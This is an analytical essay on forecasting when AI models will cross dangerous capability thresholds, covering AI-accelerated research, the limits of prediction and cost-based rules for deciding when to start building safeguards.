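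Several forecasting models let users supply their own assumptions. Whitfill and colleagues released a web tool that converts any path of compute, measured in processing operations or dollars, into a path of time horizons. Cotra's 2020 model also had adjustable inputs. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson, who built on her model in 2023, closely estimated companies' willingness to spend and the price of computing. Their dates were still far too late, chiefly because of what they assumed about algorithms.

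Being able to adjust a forecast's inputs is useful only if someone adjusts the right one. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the input she had researched least, yet her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical estimate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it treated such inputs as fixed values. Using a wide distribution for algorithmic progress would have widened the forecast's overall range, and a sensitivity check might have shown how much the forecast depended on that input.

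### When AI speeds up AI research

The hardest condition to handle is AI speeding up AI research. Whitfill and colleagues exclude it by assuming that compute, not labour, limits research. If AI systems supply useful research labour, algorithms could improve faster even while compute growth slows. The condition also depends partly on the capabilities the panel is forecasting, because more capable models speed up the research that produces their successors.

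METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected conditional forecasts from 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. It asked them whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, defined as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

| Condition | Experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
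|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

This condition nearly closed the gap between the groups, so much of their disagreement may be about whether AI will manage such projects. Both groups would have learned little from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many members already expected it. If one person had given both of the superforecasters' median answers, those answers would imply at most a 44% chance that the condition holds (8 ÷ 18). With 18 participants, though, a few different answers could shift these medians.

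The best measurement so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has been roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

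The figure depends on which models METR includes and how it analyses them. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which METR says may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with slower progress, in which capabilities jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old pace. The unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders can't examine them.

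*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up is tentative, and it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

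Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the *AI 2027* group's forecasts earlier. It converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). The group's members now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up the AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given even odds of such an AI before 2029.

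They reached the new date partly by conditioning. Their model simulates many possible futures, and they kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median date moved later, because the simulations that passed the first filter typically had even steeper growth than the two figures imply.

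Before METR's report, however, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The filter therefore discards at least 96% of the simulations, and the rest may be either the few realistic ones or just the least bad results of a model whose structure is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. Most of their simpler extrapolations also gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, so the case for 2027 doesn't rest on the filtered model alone.

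It depends heavily on one uncertain number. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes about 1.2 to 2.4. The low end would not be surprising, since Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. In a later post, *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in acceleration can shift such dates dramatically.

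Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Yet on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help can be valuable at many stages without much shortening the whole process, so both statements could be true. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between them.

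Even if Google's finding still holds, it is only modest reassurance about a crossing date, because that date depends on the first model to cross anywhere. Stronger reassurance would come from evidence that Anthropic's acceleration is smaller than METR thinks, or that it doesn't extend beyond well-specified tasks to the dangerous capability in question.

The planner can add this condition as a fourth scenario. Suppose the panel moves 20 of the 60 percentage points from trend growth to a scenario in which AI doubles the pace, so that models cross around month 9, with a standard deviation of 3 months. The overall standard deviation rises only from 15.3 months to 16.7. But the date by which there is a 10% chance that models have crossed moves from month 13 to between months 8 and 9, and a safeguard that takes nine months to build would not be ready by then even if work began today. Before halving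 any date, the planner should check that the panel's 18 months don't already include some of the speed-up.

### Conditions that never come true

Only one of the scenarios will happen, so the panel's forecasts for the others will never be scored. If each question has a 10% chance of ending in a pause, the panel needs about 200 questions to collect 20 scored forecasts for that scenario, and even 20 are weak evidence about coverage. One pause would also affect every open question, so those 20 forecasts would all be scored because of the same event. Panel members also have little reason to work hard on a forecast that will probably never be scored.

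Crox's check of Davidson's model against measured growth rates avoids part of this problem. The model gives a date for any set of inputs, so nobody had to specify those growth rates in advance. Once the outcome is known, rerunning the model with measured inputs can show whether the error came from the model or its original inputs. This works only if the forecaster publishes the model, and a panel's judgments can't be rerun this way.

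Sometimes nobody can tell which scenario is under way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A planner with one schedule for before the threshold and another for after it would not have known in July which to follow.

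### What a pause would change

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because decision-makers can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether their actions would change it. They want forecasters to estimate how dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. An ordinary conditional forecast can badly misestimate this effect, because the scenario and the crossing date may share a cause.

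Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and a pause always delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by 24 months. Governments are more likely to order a pause when progress is fast and frightening.

| Progress | Chance of a pause | Crossing without a pause | Crossing with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | Month 12 | Month 36 |
| Slow | 20% | Month 36 | Month 60 |

Progress is fast in 80% of the cases with a pause, so the expected crossing is month 41 given a pause and month 31 given no pause. Someone who compared the two forecasts would conclude that a pause delays the crossing by ten months, although the delay is 24 months in every case. Statisticians write the forecast given a pause as E[T | pause] and the forecast for a pause imposed regardless of circumstances as E[T | do(pause)], which is month 48 here.

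With compute, the error can run in the opposite direction. Todd describes a cycle in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. If compute growth slows because customers are disappointed, the models were probably already improving slowly, and both problems will delay the crossing. A law that capped compute while models were selling well would limit only compute, so it could delay the crossing by less than the conditional forecast implies. Companies might also respond to a cap by putting more effort into algorithms, and forecasters could not observe that response in data from periods without a cap.

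Whitfill and colleagues describe their link between compute and time horizons as causal. Their comparison within model families supports part of this claim, because it varies compute while holding algorithms fixed. The rest of the claim depends on their assumption about research, which a compute cap would test.

An organiser who wants to know the effect of a pause itself can at least ask about that effect directly. Members asked "When will models cross the threshold if governments pause AI development next year?" are prompted to imagine the events that would lead to a pause. The organiser can instead ask them to keep everything known today fixed and suppose that a pause begins next month for reasons unrelated to AI progress. Members may still find this hard to imagine, and their answers remain judgments.

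The 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but they published it with a call for such a slowdown. If governments or companies respond, the crossing may come later, and the delay would not show that the forecast was wrong. A government deciding whether to pause needs to know how many months a pause would delay the crossing, which is 24 in the example. The company's planner has no say in whether a pause happens. If one is announced, the planner should plan around month 41, because the announcement is itself evidence that progress is fast.

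## Whether some capability surprises are unforecastable in principle

Conditional forecasts narrow the range of dates within a scenario, but some of the remaining spread comes from discoveries that nobody has made yet. Several philosophers and researchers have argued that no forecaster could remove this part of the error. If they are right, the planner's company should spend money on preparation instead of on trying to forecast that part better. But if the company accepts their argument and they are wrong, it may give up on errors that somebody could have corrected.

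Missed forecasts don't prove that a capability was unforecastable in principle, because forecasters can miss things they could have predicted. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. This could be because the dates were unpredictable, or because the forecasters never checked their methods against results. Biosecurity experts expected AI to match virologists only after 2030, but anyone who tested AI against virologists could have corrected them. To show that a surprise was unforecastable in principle, one would have to argue that forecasters could not have predicted it even with the best use of the information obtainable at the time.

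### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who aimed it at thinkers such as Marx who claimed to have found laws of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five-step summary that Popper gave in 1957. Three steps matter for crossing dates:

1. What people come to know has a strong influence on history.
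2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course that history will take.

McDonough uses the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population and food supply trends of his day. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's reason for it, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who predicted a discovery in full detail would already have made it. For example, a forecaster who could describe the training method that will push a model past a biological capability threshold would have invented that method, and a company could use it now.

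Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* replies that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it yet. Similarly, a professor can truthfully tell students that they won't know the answers to the questions they don't know, but that doesn't establish that there are any such questions. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably shape the future, but it bases this belief on past experience rather than on logic alone.

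A more useful reply is that a forecaster can estimate a crossing date without knowing the method behind the ability. Some people predicted television early in the twentieth century without knowing how to build one. Trends can supply dates in the same way. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Someone who extended that trend in 1990 could have predicted fairly well when computing would reach much lower prices, without knowing how to design the later chips.

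According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, whereas human society is not isolated and does not repeat itself. This is a good objection to treating METR's time-horizon trend as a law, but a weaker one to a planner who wants a probability distribution for the next few years. Popper also allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions.

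The uncertainty that unforeseen discoveries add to a crossing date depends on how many of them the crossing requires. Suppose discoveries arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and models cross the threshold once researchers have made k of them. The standard deviation of the time until the crossing is then its mean divided by √k. The table shows three cases with the same expected date.

| Discoveries still needed | Expected crossing | Standard deviation | Date with a 10% chance of an earlier crossing |
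|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 24 | 24 months | Month 2 or 3 |
| 4 | Month 24 | 12 months | Month 10 or 11 |
| 16 | Month 24 | 6 months | Month 17 |

When progress depends on 16 discoveries, early and late arrivals largely cancel out, so a trend forecast works even though nobody can describe any of the discoveries in advance. Genewein and colleagues think AI algorithms have mostly improved this way. They estimate that efficiency has roughly tripled each year, largely through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind current language models.

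The first row of the table describes the cases that worry people most. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superhuman AI, gives an example on its page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear chain reactions and helped warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. The page also points out that the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved from 2049 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. The second example is weaker, because large revisions show that the earlier forecasts were poor, but not whether better ones were possible.

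Current AI models are also worse at predicting whether an advance will happen than at predicting how. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on scientific advances made after their training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the right mechanism from a list 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, no model got more than 53% right, and answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. The multiple-choice questions supplied the idea that a forecaster would otherwise have to invent, so these results do not contradict Popper. They suggest that someone who understands how a dangerous capability could arise may still have little idea when it will.

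### Sudden gains in ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. If a dangerous capability emerges this way, its test scores will stay near zero until a model is large enough to have it, and forecasters will have no trend to extend.

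As Sarma and colleagues recount, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps in capability disappear when researchers score the probability a model gives to the right answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. For example, if a model must get all ten steps of a task right, a steady rise with scale in its success rate on each step can look like a sudden jump in its score on the whole task.

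| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Forecasters who see only the right-hand column will be surprised by the last few models, but they could see the rise coming if they measured single steps. Failing to predict this sort of jump is therefore a correctable error.

But *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) notes that many jumps remain even with better scoring, and that pass-or-fail scores often reflect real-world usefulness best. The second point applies to dangerous capabilities, since an attacker gains little from getting nine steps out of ten right. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the other 28, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated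 or showed no trend.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two ways to detect an ability before ordinary tests do. PassUntil measures very small chances of success, which an ordinary test would record as zero, and uses them to predict how larger models will perform. The other method gives small models extra training on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and then extrapolates to estimate the scale at which it would appear without that training. Both methods require someone to have already identified the ability and written a test for it.

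### Luck between training runs

Even a perfect test would leave some randomness, because two training runs with the same data and settings can produce models with different abilities. Each run starts from random numbers, which researchers generate from a *seed*. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, only one of which had learned a general method. The split remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error.

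The chance of success rose gradually with model size, although the most common result jumped. Anyone who trained one model at each size would probably have seen a sudden breakthrough, at a size that depended on the random seed. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split across 80 seeds when they reset part of a real language model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained it further. A version three times as large, trained on the same data, reliably relearned to answer multiple-choice questions.

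In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that luck also affects when an ability appears within a run. They studied ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to repeat a sequence the model had already seen. Some of the smallest models never learned it, but every model with at least 160 million parameters did, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

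Developers train their largest models far too rarely to average over random seeds, so a forecaster cannot know whether a particular run will be lucky. But the industry's crossing date depends only on the first success by any developer, which is easier to predict. Suppose five companies each train one model per generation, and each model has a 10% chance of reaching the capability in the next generation and a 30% chance in the one after. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one model has reached it is 41% after one generation and 90% after two, compared with 37% after two for a single company. In this example, luck still shifts the industry's crossing date by about a generation, which matters when safeguards take nine months to build.

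These experiments used models thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones. Larger models learned the same tasks more reliably, so luck may matter less as models grow. But it may still matter on harder tasks, at the limit of what the largest models can learn. Nobody can check this without repeating very expensive training runs.

### A forecast made during training

Baherwani and colleagues found a cause inside the model for differences between random seeds, which might otherwise seem like chance that no forecaster could reduce. A transformer uses *attention* to select which earlier words matter for the next one, and sudden gains in ability coincided with learning particular attention patterns. When the researchers copied those patterns into a version of the model saved just before the gain, most of the missing ability appeared. If forecasters can measure such patterns as they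 form, they may be able to predict the gain.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used a warning sign inside small transformers to forecast the emergence of *induction*, the ability to recognise that a passage is repeating and continue it. Before a model can do this, it usually develops an attention component that attends to the previous word. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds, and treated the appearance of this component as a warning that induction would emerge.

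Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of training. Training loss, the usual measure of progress during a run, ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then set 90% ranges and tested them on runs not used to set them.

| Test | Outcomes inside the 90% range |
|---|---|
| Held-out seeds, same settings | 15 of 15 |
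| Wider model, less repetition in the data | 10 of 10 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| New learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 |

Howe fixed the rules for the last three tests before those runs existed. The revised rule multiplies the time of the alarm by about 1.19 instead of adding 975 steps. The revision was necessary because the gap between alarm and ability grew when training was slower. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, made the gap 2.3 times as long.

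False alarms were a harder problem. In an artificial language where looking at the preceding word was useful for something other than induction, the simple alarm went off in all ten runs that Howe had prevented from learning induction. Combining the alarm with early signs of induction removed these false alarms.

Howe states that the study does not show that the method works for frontier models. Unlike induction, most dangerous capabilities have no known precursor. Developers of frontier models also have no collection of similar runs from which to set the ranges, and no runs with the capability deliberately blocked that they could use to check for false alarms.

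Even if the method worked at that scale, it would give little warning. In a three-month training run, 15% is about two weeks. That could be enough time to restrict access to the model or stop the run, but it wouldn't help a planner whose safeguards take nine months. The study does refute the claim that sudden gains are inherently unpredictable, since measuring the right component made it possible to predict dates that looked random from the loss alone.

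### Complex systems and the limits of computation

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, describe AI and its surroundings as a complex system, in which many parts interact, small changes can have large effects and outcomes feed back into causes. They argue that such systems are inherently unpredictable, and they compare the sudden appearance of new abilities to phase transitions, such as water boiling at a certain temperature.

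An abrupt change can be predictable. Anyone who knows a kettle's temperature, its boiling point and how fast it heats can say when it will boil. With AI, forecasters can measure the growth of effective compute reasonably well but don't know how much a capability requires. Genewein and colleagues put that growth at about tenfold a year, so a forecaster who knew the required amount only to within a factor of ten would be uncertain about the date by about a year. That is a large error, but better evidence about the required amount would reduce it.

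Mathematicians have proved some limits on prediction. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof is that if such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what is predicted, making the prediction wrong. Popper made a related argument, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, so no society can predict its own future knowledge.

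Neither result has much bearing on when an AI system will cross a capability threshold. Turing's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program will ever stop, whereas a planner asks about one process over a few years. Running a program for a million steps always settles whether it stops within that limit. Popper's argument concerns the content of a result, which can be unknown even when its timing is known. A programmer may know that a calculation will finish on Friday without knowing what number it will produce.

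Chaos is a more practical limit. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting point grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days. This is why nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day months ahead. Anyone in London can still predict that July will be warmer than January, because seasonal averages don't depend on the exact starting conditions. Forecasting whether any model will cross a capability threshold within two years is more like predicting the season, unless the crossing depends on one small event, such as whether a particular researcher tries a particular idea.

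When growth is fast, uncertainty about its rate also affects forecasts of when a level will be reached less than forecasts of the level at a given date. Genewein and colleagues warn that with exponential or faster growth, uncertainty margins "rapidly explode". Suppose that effective compute grows either fivefold or tenfold a year. After five years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of 32. But they put a thousandfold increase 4.3 and 3 years away, a gap of only 16 months. Self-reinforcing growth can bring the dates of successive thresholds even closer together, although the date when the acceleration begins may remain very uncertain.

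### When a forecast changes the outcome

Unlike the date of an eclipse, a crossing date may depend on what forecasters publish. Sarma and colleagues call this *reflexivity*. A forecast of rapid progress can attract money and talent, which bring the crossing forward, or alarm regulators, who may delay it. McDonough gives Marx's prediction as an example of one that undermined itself, because capitalists could read Marx's account of capitalism's faults and correct them.

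Reflexivity can also make a forecast more accurate. Moore's law began as an observation about the number of components on a chip. The semiconductor industry then used it as a baseline for its plans, and each company knew it would fall behind if it missed the schedule. Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as Sarma and colleagues report.

The argument for permanent error requires more than an effect on the outcome. It also requires that the forecaster can't allow for the effect. Suppose that models would cross a threshold in month 24 if nobody published a forecast, and that earlier published dates cause more regulation:

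crossing date = 24 + 0.5 × (36 − published date).

If the panel publishes month 24, the crossing moves to month 30, so the forecast is six months too early. If it publishes month 28, the crossing happens in month 28. A forecaster who knows how people will respond can therefore publish a date that stays correct after they read it.

An all-or-nothing response to a forecast can make every published date wrong. Suppose governments impose a 24-month pause if the published date for crossing a capability threshold is earlier than month 30, and otherwise do nothing. Publishing a date before month 30 delays the crossing to month 48, while publishing month 30 or later leaves it at month 24. The panel can still publish both conditional dates, month 24 without a pause and month 48 with one.

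In practice nobody knows how people will respond to a given forecast. The remaining error is uncertainty about politics and investment, and it cannot fall to zero, because people decide how to react only after they have read the forecast. The size of this error depends on how many people read the forecast. A company's private forecast will hardly affect when its competitors cross the threshold, but a widely read scenario such as *AI 2027* might.

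### The mathematics case

A recent surprise in mathematics is a test case for these arguments. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, when about 6% of the predicted time had passed. Todd himself had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

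Nobody could have described the proof in advance, as Popper's argument implies, but forecasting its date didn't require knowing the proof. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 25% when OpenAI announced o3, in the same month as the survey. As Kolt and colleagues note, the mathematician Terence Tao had expected those problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". AI Digest's respondents then forecast the score at the end of 2025 almost exactly, so at least the first year of the trend was predictable.

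Todd had assumed too slow a pace, as in the FrontierMath forecast, but had also expected that producing new insights would be harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. Part of the surprise again came from a missing measurement, because in 2024 there was little evidence of how much harder it would be. Researchers could have collected some by testing each new model on a graded set of minor open problems.

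The survey may also have measured respondents' expectations poorly. Sarma and colleagues report that in an earlier large survey of AI researchers, changing how a question was framed moved estimates by 10 to 15 years. That is too little to explain a 28-year error, but it suggests that many respondents had no firm date in mind. The median of 2054 also does not show what probability respondents gave to the 2020s.

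According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success shows that at least one well-informed person considered the progress likely, but not that anyone could have known it would happen.

Many people make public predictions about AI, and some will be right by luck. If 200 commentators know nothing about the date and each has a 2% chance of making a bold early prediction, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them will make it. We should therefore expect a single correct outlier even if the date was completely unpredictable. Separating foresight from luck would require Schmidt's full record, including the misses, or the reasoning behind this forecast. If the reasoning identified a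 cause that later proved decisive, it would be much better evidence than the date alone.

Schmidt also had seven more months of evidence than the survey's respondents, in a period when models were improving quickly. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad the same month he made his forecast. His success therefore doesn't show what a good forecaster could have known in December 2024. With the evidence available then, a forecaster could have defended a much higher probability for the 2020s than a median of 2054 suggests, but probably not a confident forecast of 2026.

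### Error in the date and error in the kind of capability

Popper's logical argument supports permanent error only about which kinds of capability will emerge, because nobody can forecast the date of an ability that nobody has thought of. Kolt and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, although its design closely resembled that of earlier models. A panel asked in 2018 to forecast a list of dangerous abilities might easily have left this one out. Companies can reduce the problem by defining thresholds in terms of harm, as Google does, so that they also cover methods nobody has foreseen. Such thresholds are harder to test, and they still don't cover harms outside the listed areas.

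Forecasts of when a capability will arrive also have other sources of irreducible error. When reaching the capability depends on one or two discoveries, the range of possible dates stays wide even if everyone knows what the capability will be, because discoveries come at irregular intervals. Random variation between training runs adds a smaller error, which methods like Howe's might remove, but only after training has begun. Reflexivity adds further error to the extent that nobody can predict how governments and investors will react to forecasts.

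Jumps that come only from the choice of metric are not evidence of either kind of permanent error, because better scoring removes them. Turing's theorem is not evidence of either kind when the question has a deadline. The comparison with complex systems is a good reason to distrust narrow forecast ranges, but it doesn't by itself show that an approximate date is unpredictable.

The planner's biological threshold already has a name, so the main concern is when it will be reached. The planner can ask the panel how many separate advances its forecast of 24 months still requires. If the members describe a long series of small improvements, a trend forecast is reasonable, provided its range reflects the real uncertainty. If they say that everything depends on one missing idea, the chance that someone will find it within nine months is about 31% under the random-arrival model, and the safeguard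 would not be ready by then even if work began today.

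## How early to start building safeguards

Preparing for the expected crossing date leaves a planner with an even chance of being late, while preparing for the earliest conceivable date may mean paying for idle safeguards for years. Better forecasting can narrow the gap between those dates but won't close it, so the planner has to choose a date between them. The right choice depends on how bad it would be to have safeguards ready too late or too early.

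### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose each month in which a model is past the threshold without safeguards costs u, and each month in which finished safeguards wait for a crossing costs o. Let p be the probability that the crossing comes before the safeguards are ready. Postponing the ready date by a month costs another u if models have already crossed and saves o if they haven't, so the expected change in cost is

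p × u − (1 − p) × o.

Postponing pays as long as this is negative. The best ready date is where it reaches zero, which happens when

p = o ÷ (o + u).

If a month of dangerous capability without safeguards is nineteen times as bad as a month in which finished safeguards sit idle, the planner should accept a 5% chance that the crossing comes before the safeguards are ready.

The rule comes from an inventory problem in which a newspaper seller has to buy copies before knowing how many customers will come. Yano (1987) studied a factory version, in which production times vary and a manager weighs the cost of storing finished goods against the cost of delivering them late. Production planners call the extra time this adds to the schedule "safety time".

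The table applies the rule to the planner's biological threshold. After bias correction, the expected crossing is in month 17, with a standard deviation of 8 months. The dates are calculated assuming that the error follows a bell curve.

| Cost of an unprotected month ÷ cost of an idle month | Accepted chance of an earlier crossing | Safeguards ready by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Month 17 |
| 3 | 25% | Month 12 |
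| 9 | 10% | Month 7 |
| 19 | 5% | Month 4 |
| 99 | 1% | 2 months ago |

The ratio must come from rough estimates. Suppose idle safeguards cost $10 million a month in staff, computing and lost business, and each unprotected month carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that does $190 billion of damage. The expected damage is $190 million a month, so the ratio is 19. Nobody knows the chance of an attack to within a factor of two, but doubling it moves the ready date by only two and a half months.

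Who pays for the damage has a larger effect. If the company would pay for only a tenth of it, the ratio based on the company's own costs is 1.9. The company would then accept a 34% chance of being late and aim for month 14, about ten months later than a government that counted all the damage.

The rule also assumes that harm grows steadily with the length of the delay, which isn't true of a permanent loss such as stolen weights. If any delay adds a fixed amount of harm, the best ready date is earlier than the rule gives.

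### The dispute over unequal costs

Anyone who uses a ratio of 19 is taking a side in a dispute that Sarma and colleagues describe. People who favour early preparation argue that preparing too late is much worse than preparing too early. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a government that prepared in the 2020s has only paid early for technical staff, evaluation tools and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

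Their opponents reply that this underestimates the harm of acting early. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present ones. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, and barriers to open-source development concentrate power in a few laboratories. Badly designed restrictions can also weaken defensive uses of AI. Some of the harm can't be measured, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Opponents add that people can defend almost any amount of precautionary spending by pointing to a sufficiently terrible outcome.

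The cost-ratio rule partly addresses that last objection. Raising the ratio from 19 to 999, as if the danger were about fifty times worse, moves the planner's ready date from month 4 to eight months ago. The shift is only about a year because each additional month of buffer removes less risk than the one before. But if very early crossings are more likely than the bell curve implies, a high ratio can justify a much longer buffer.

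Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for measures that are useful whichever timeline turns out to be right. For security and safety, they advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is much worse than building evaluation infrastructure too soon. This argument is convincing for evaluation infrastructure, which burdens hardly anyone before it is needed, but less so for strict limits on users, which are what opponents mostly object to.

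A company can often separate the two costs by building a safeguard early and switching it on later. Suppose that of the $10 million a month, only $2 million is upkeep and the rest is business lost once the safeguard is active. The ratio for having it built is then 95, and the accepted chance of being late falls to about 1%. The company can wait for better evidence before deciding when to switch it on. But an inactive safeguard still goes out of date as models change, and engineers learn less from it than from one in daily use.

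### From a ready date to a start date

Building time is uncertain too. Work that starts in month s and takes B months is late if the crossing date T comes before s + B, or equivalently if T − B is less than s. If T and B are independent and both follow bell curves, T − B follows one as well. Its mean is the difference between their means, and its variance is the sum of their variances. So

start = expected crossing − expected build time − z × √(crossing variance + build variance),

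where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves the accepted probability in the early tail. For 5%, z is 1.645.

The planner's safeguard takes 9 months to build, with a standard deviation of 3. The start date is therefore

17 − 9 − 1.645 × √(64 + 9) = 8 − 14.1 = −6.1.

Work should have begun six months ago. The next table compares that start date with later ones, at a cost ratio of 19. The last column gives the total of both kinds of cost in idle months.

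| Start of work | Chance of being late | Average delay if late | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months ago | 5% | 3.6 months | 18 |
| Today | 17% | 4.6 months | 24 |
| Month 3 | 28% | 5.3 months | 35 |
| Month 8 | 50% | 6.8 months | 68 |

Today is the best start date still available. Starting in month 8, the date that simple subtraction gives, has nearly three times the expected loss of starting today. Waiting even one month adds at least as much expected loss as leaving safeguards idle for two and a half months.

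To get back to 5% by building faster, the company would have to finish the safeguards in about 3 months instead of 9. A better forecast could also get it back to 5%, but the standard deviation of the crossing date would have to fall from 8 months to less than 4, and the research to improve the forecast would have to finish immediately. Making the build time perfectly predictable would gain less than a month.

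Safeguards with several parts need an earlier start. *Generalized newsboy model to compute the optimal planned lead times* (2002) treats a similar problem in factories, where a product needs several components with random delivery times. If the planner's safeguard consists of three independent parts, each still taking 9 months on average with a standard deviation of 3, the slowest takes 11.5 months on average, and the start date moves back another two months, to eight months ago.

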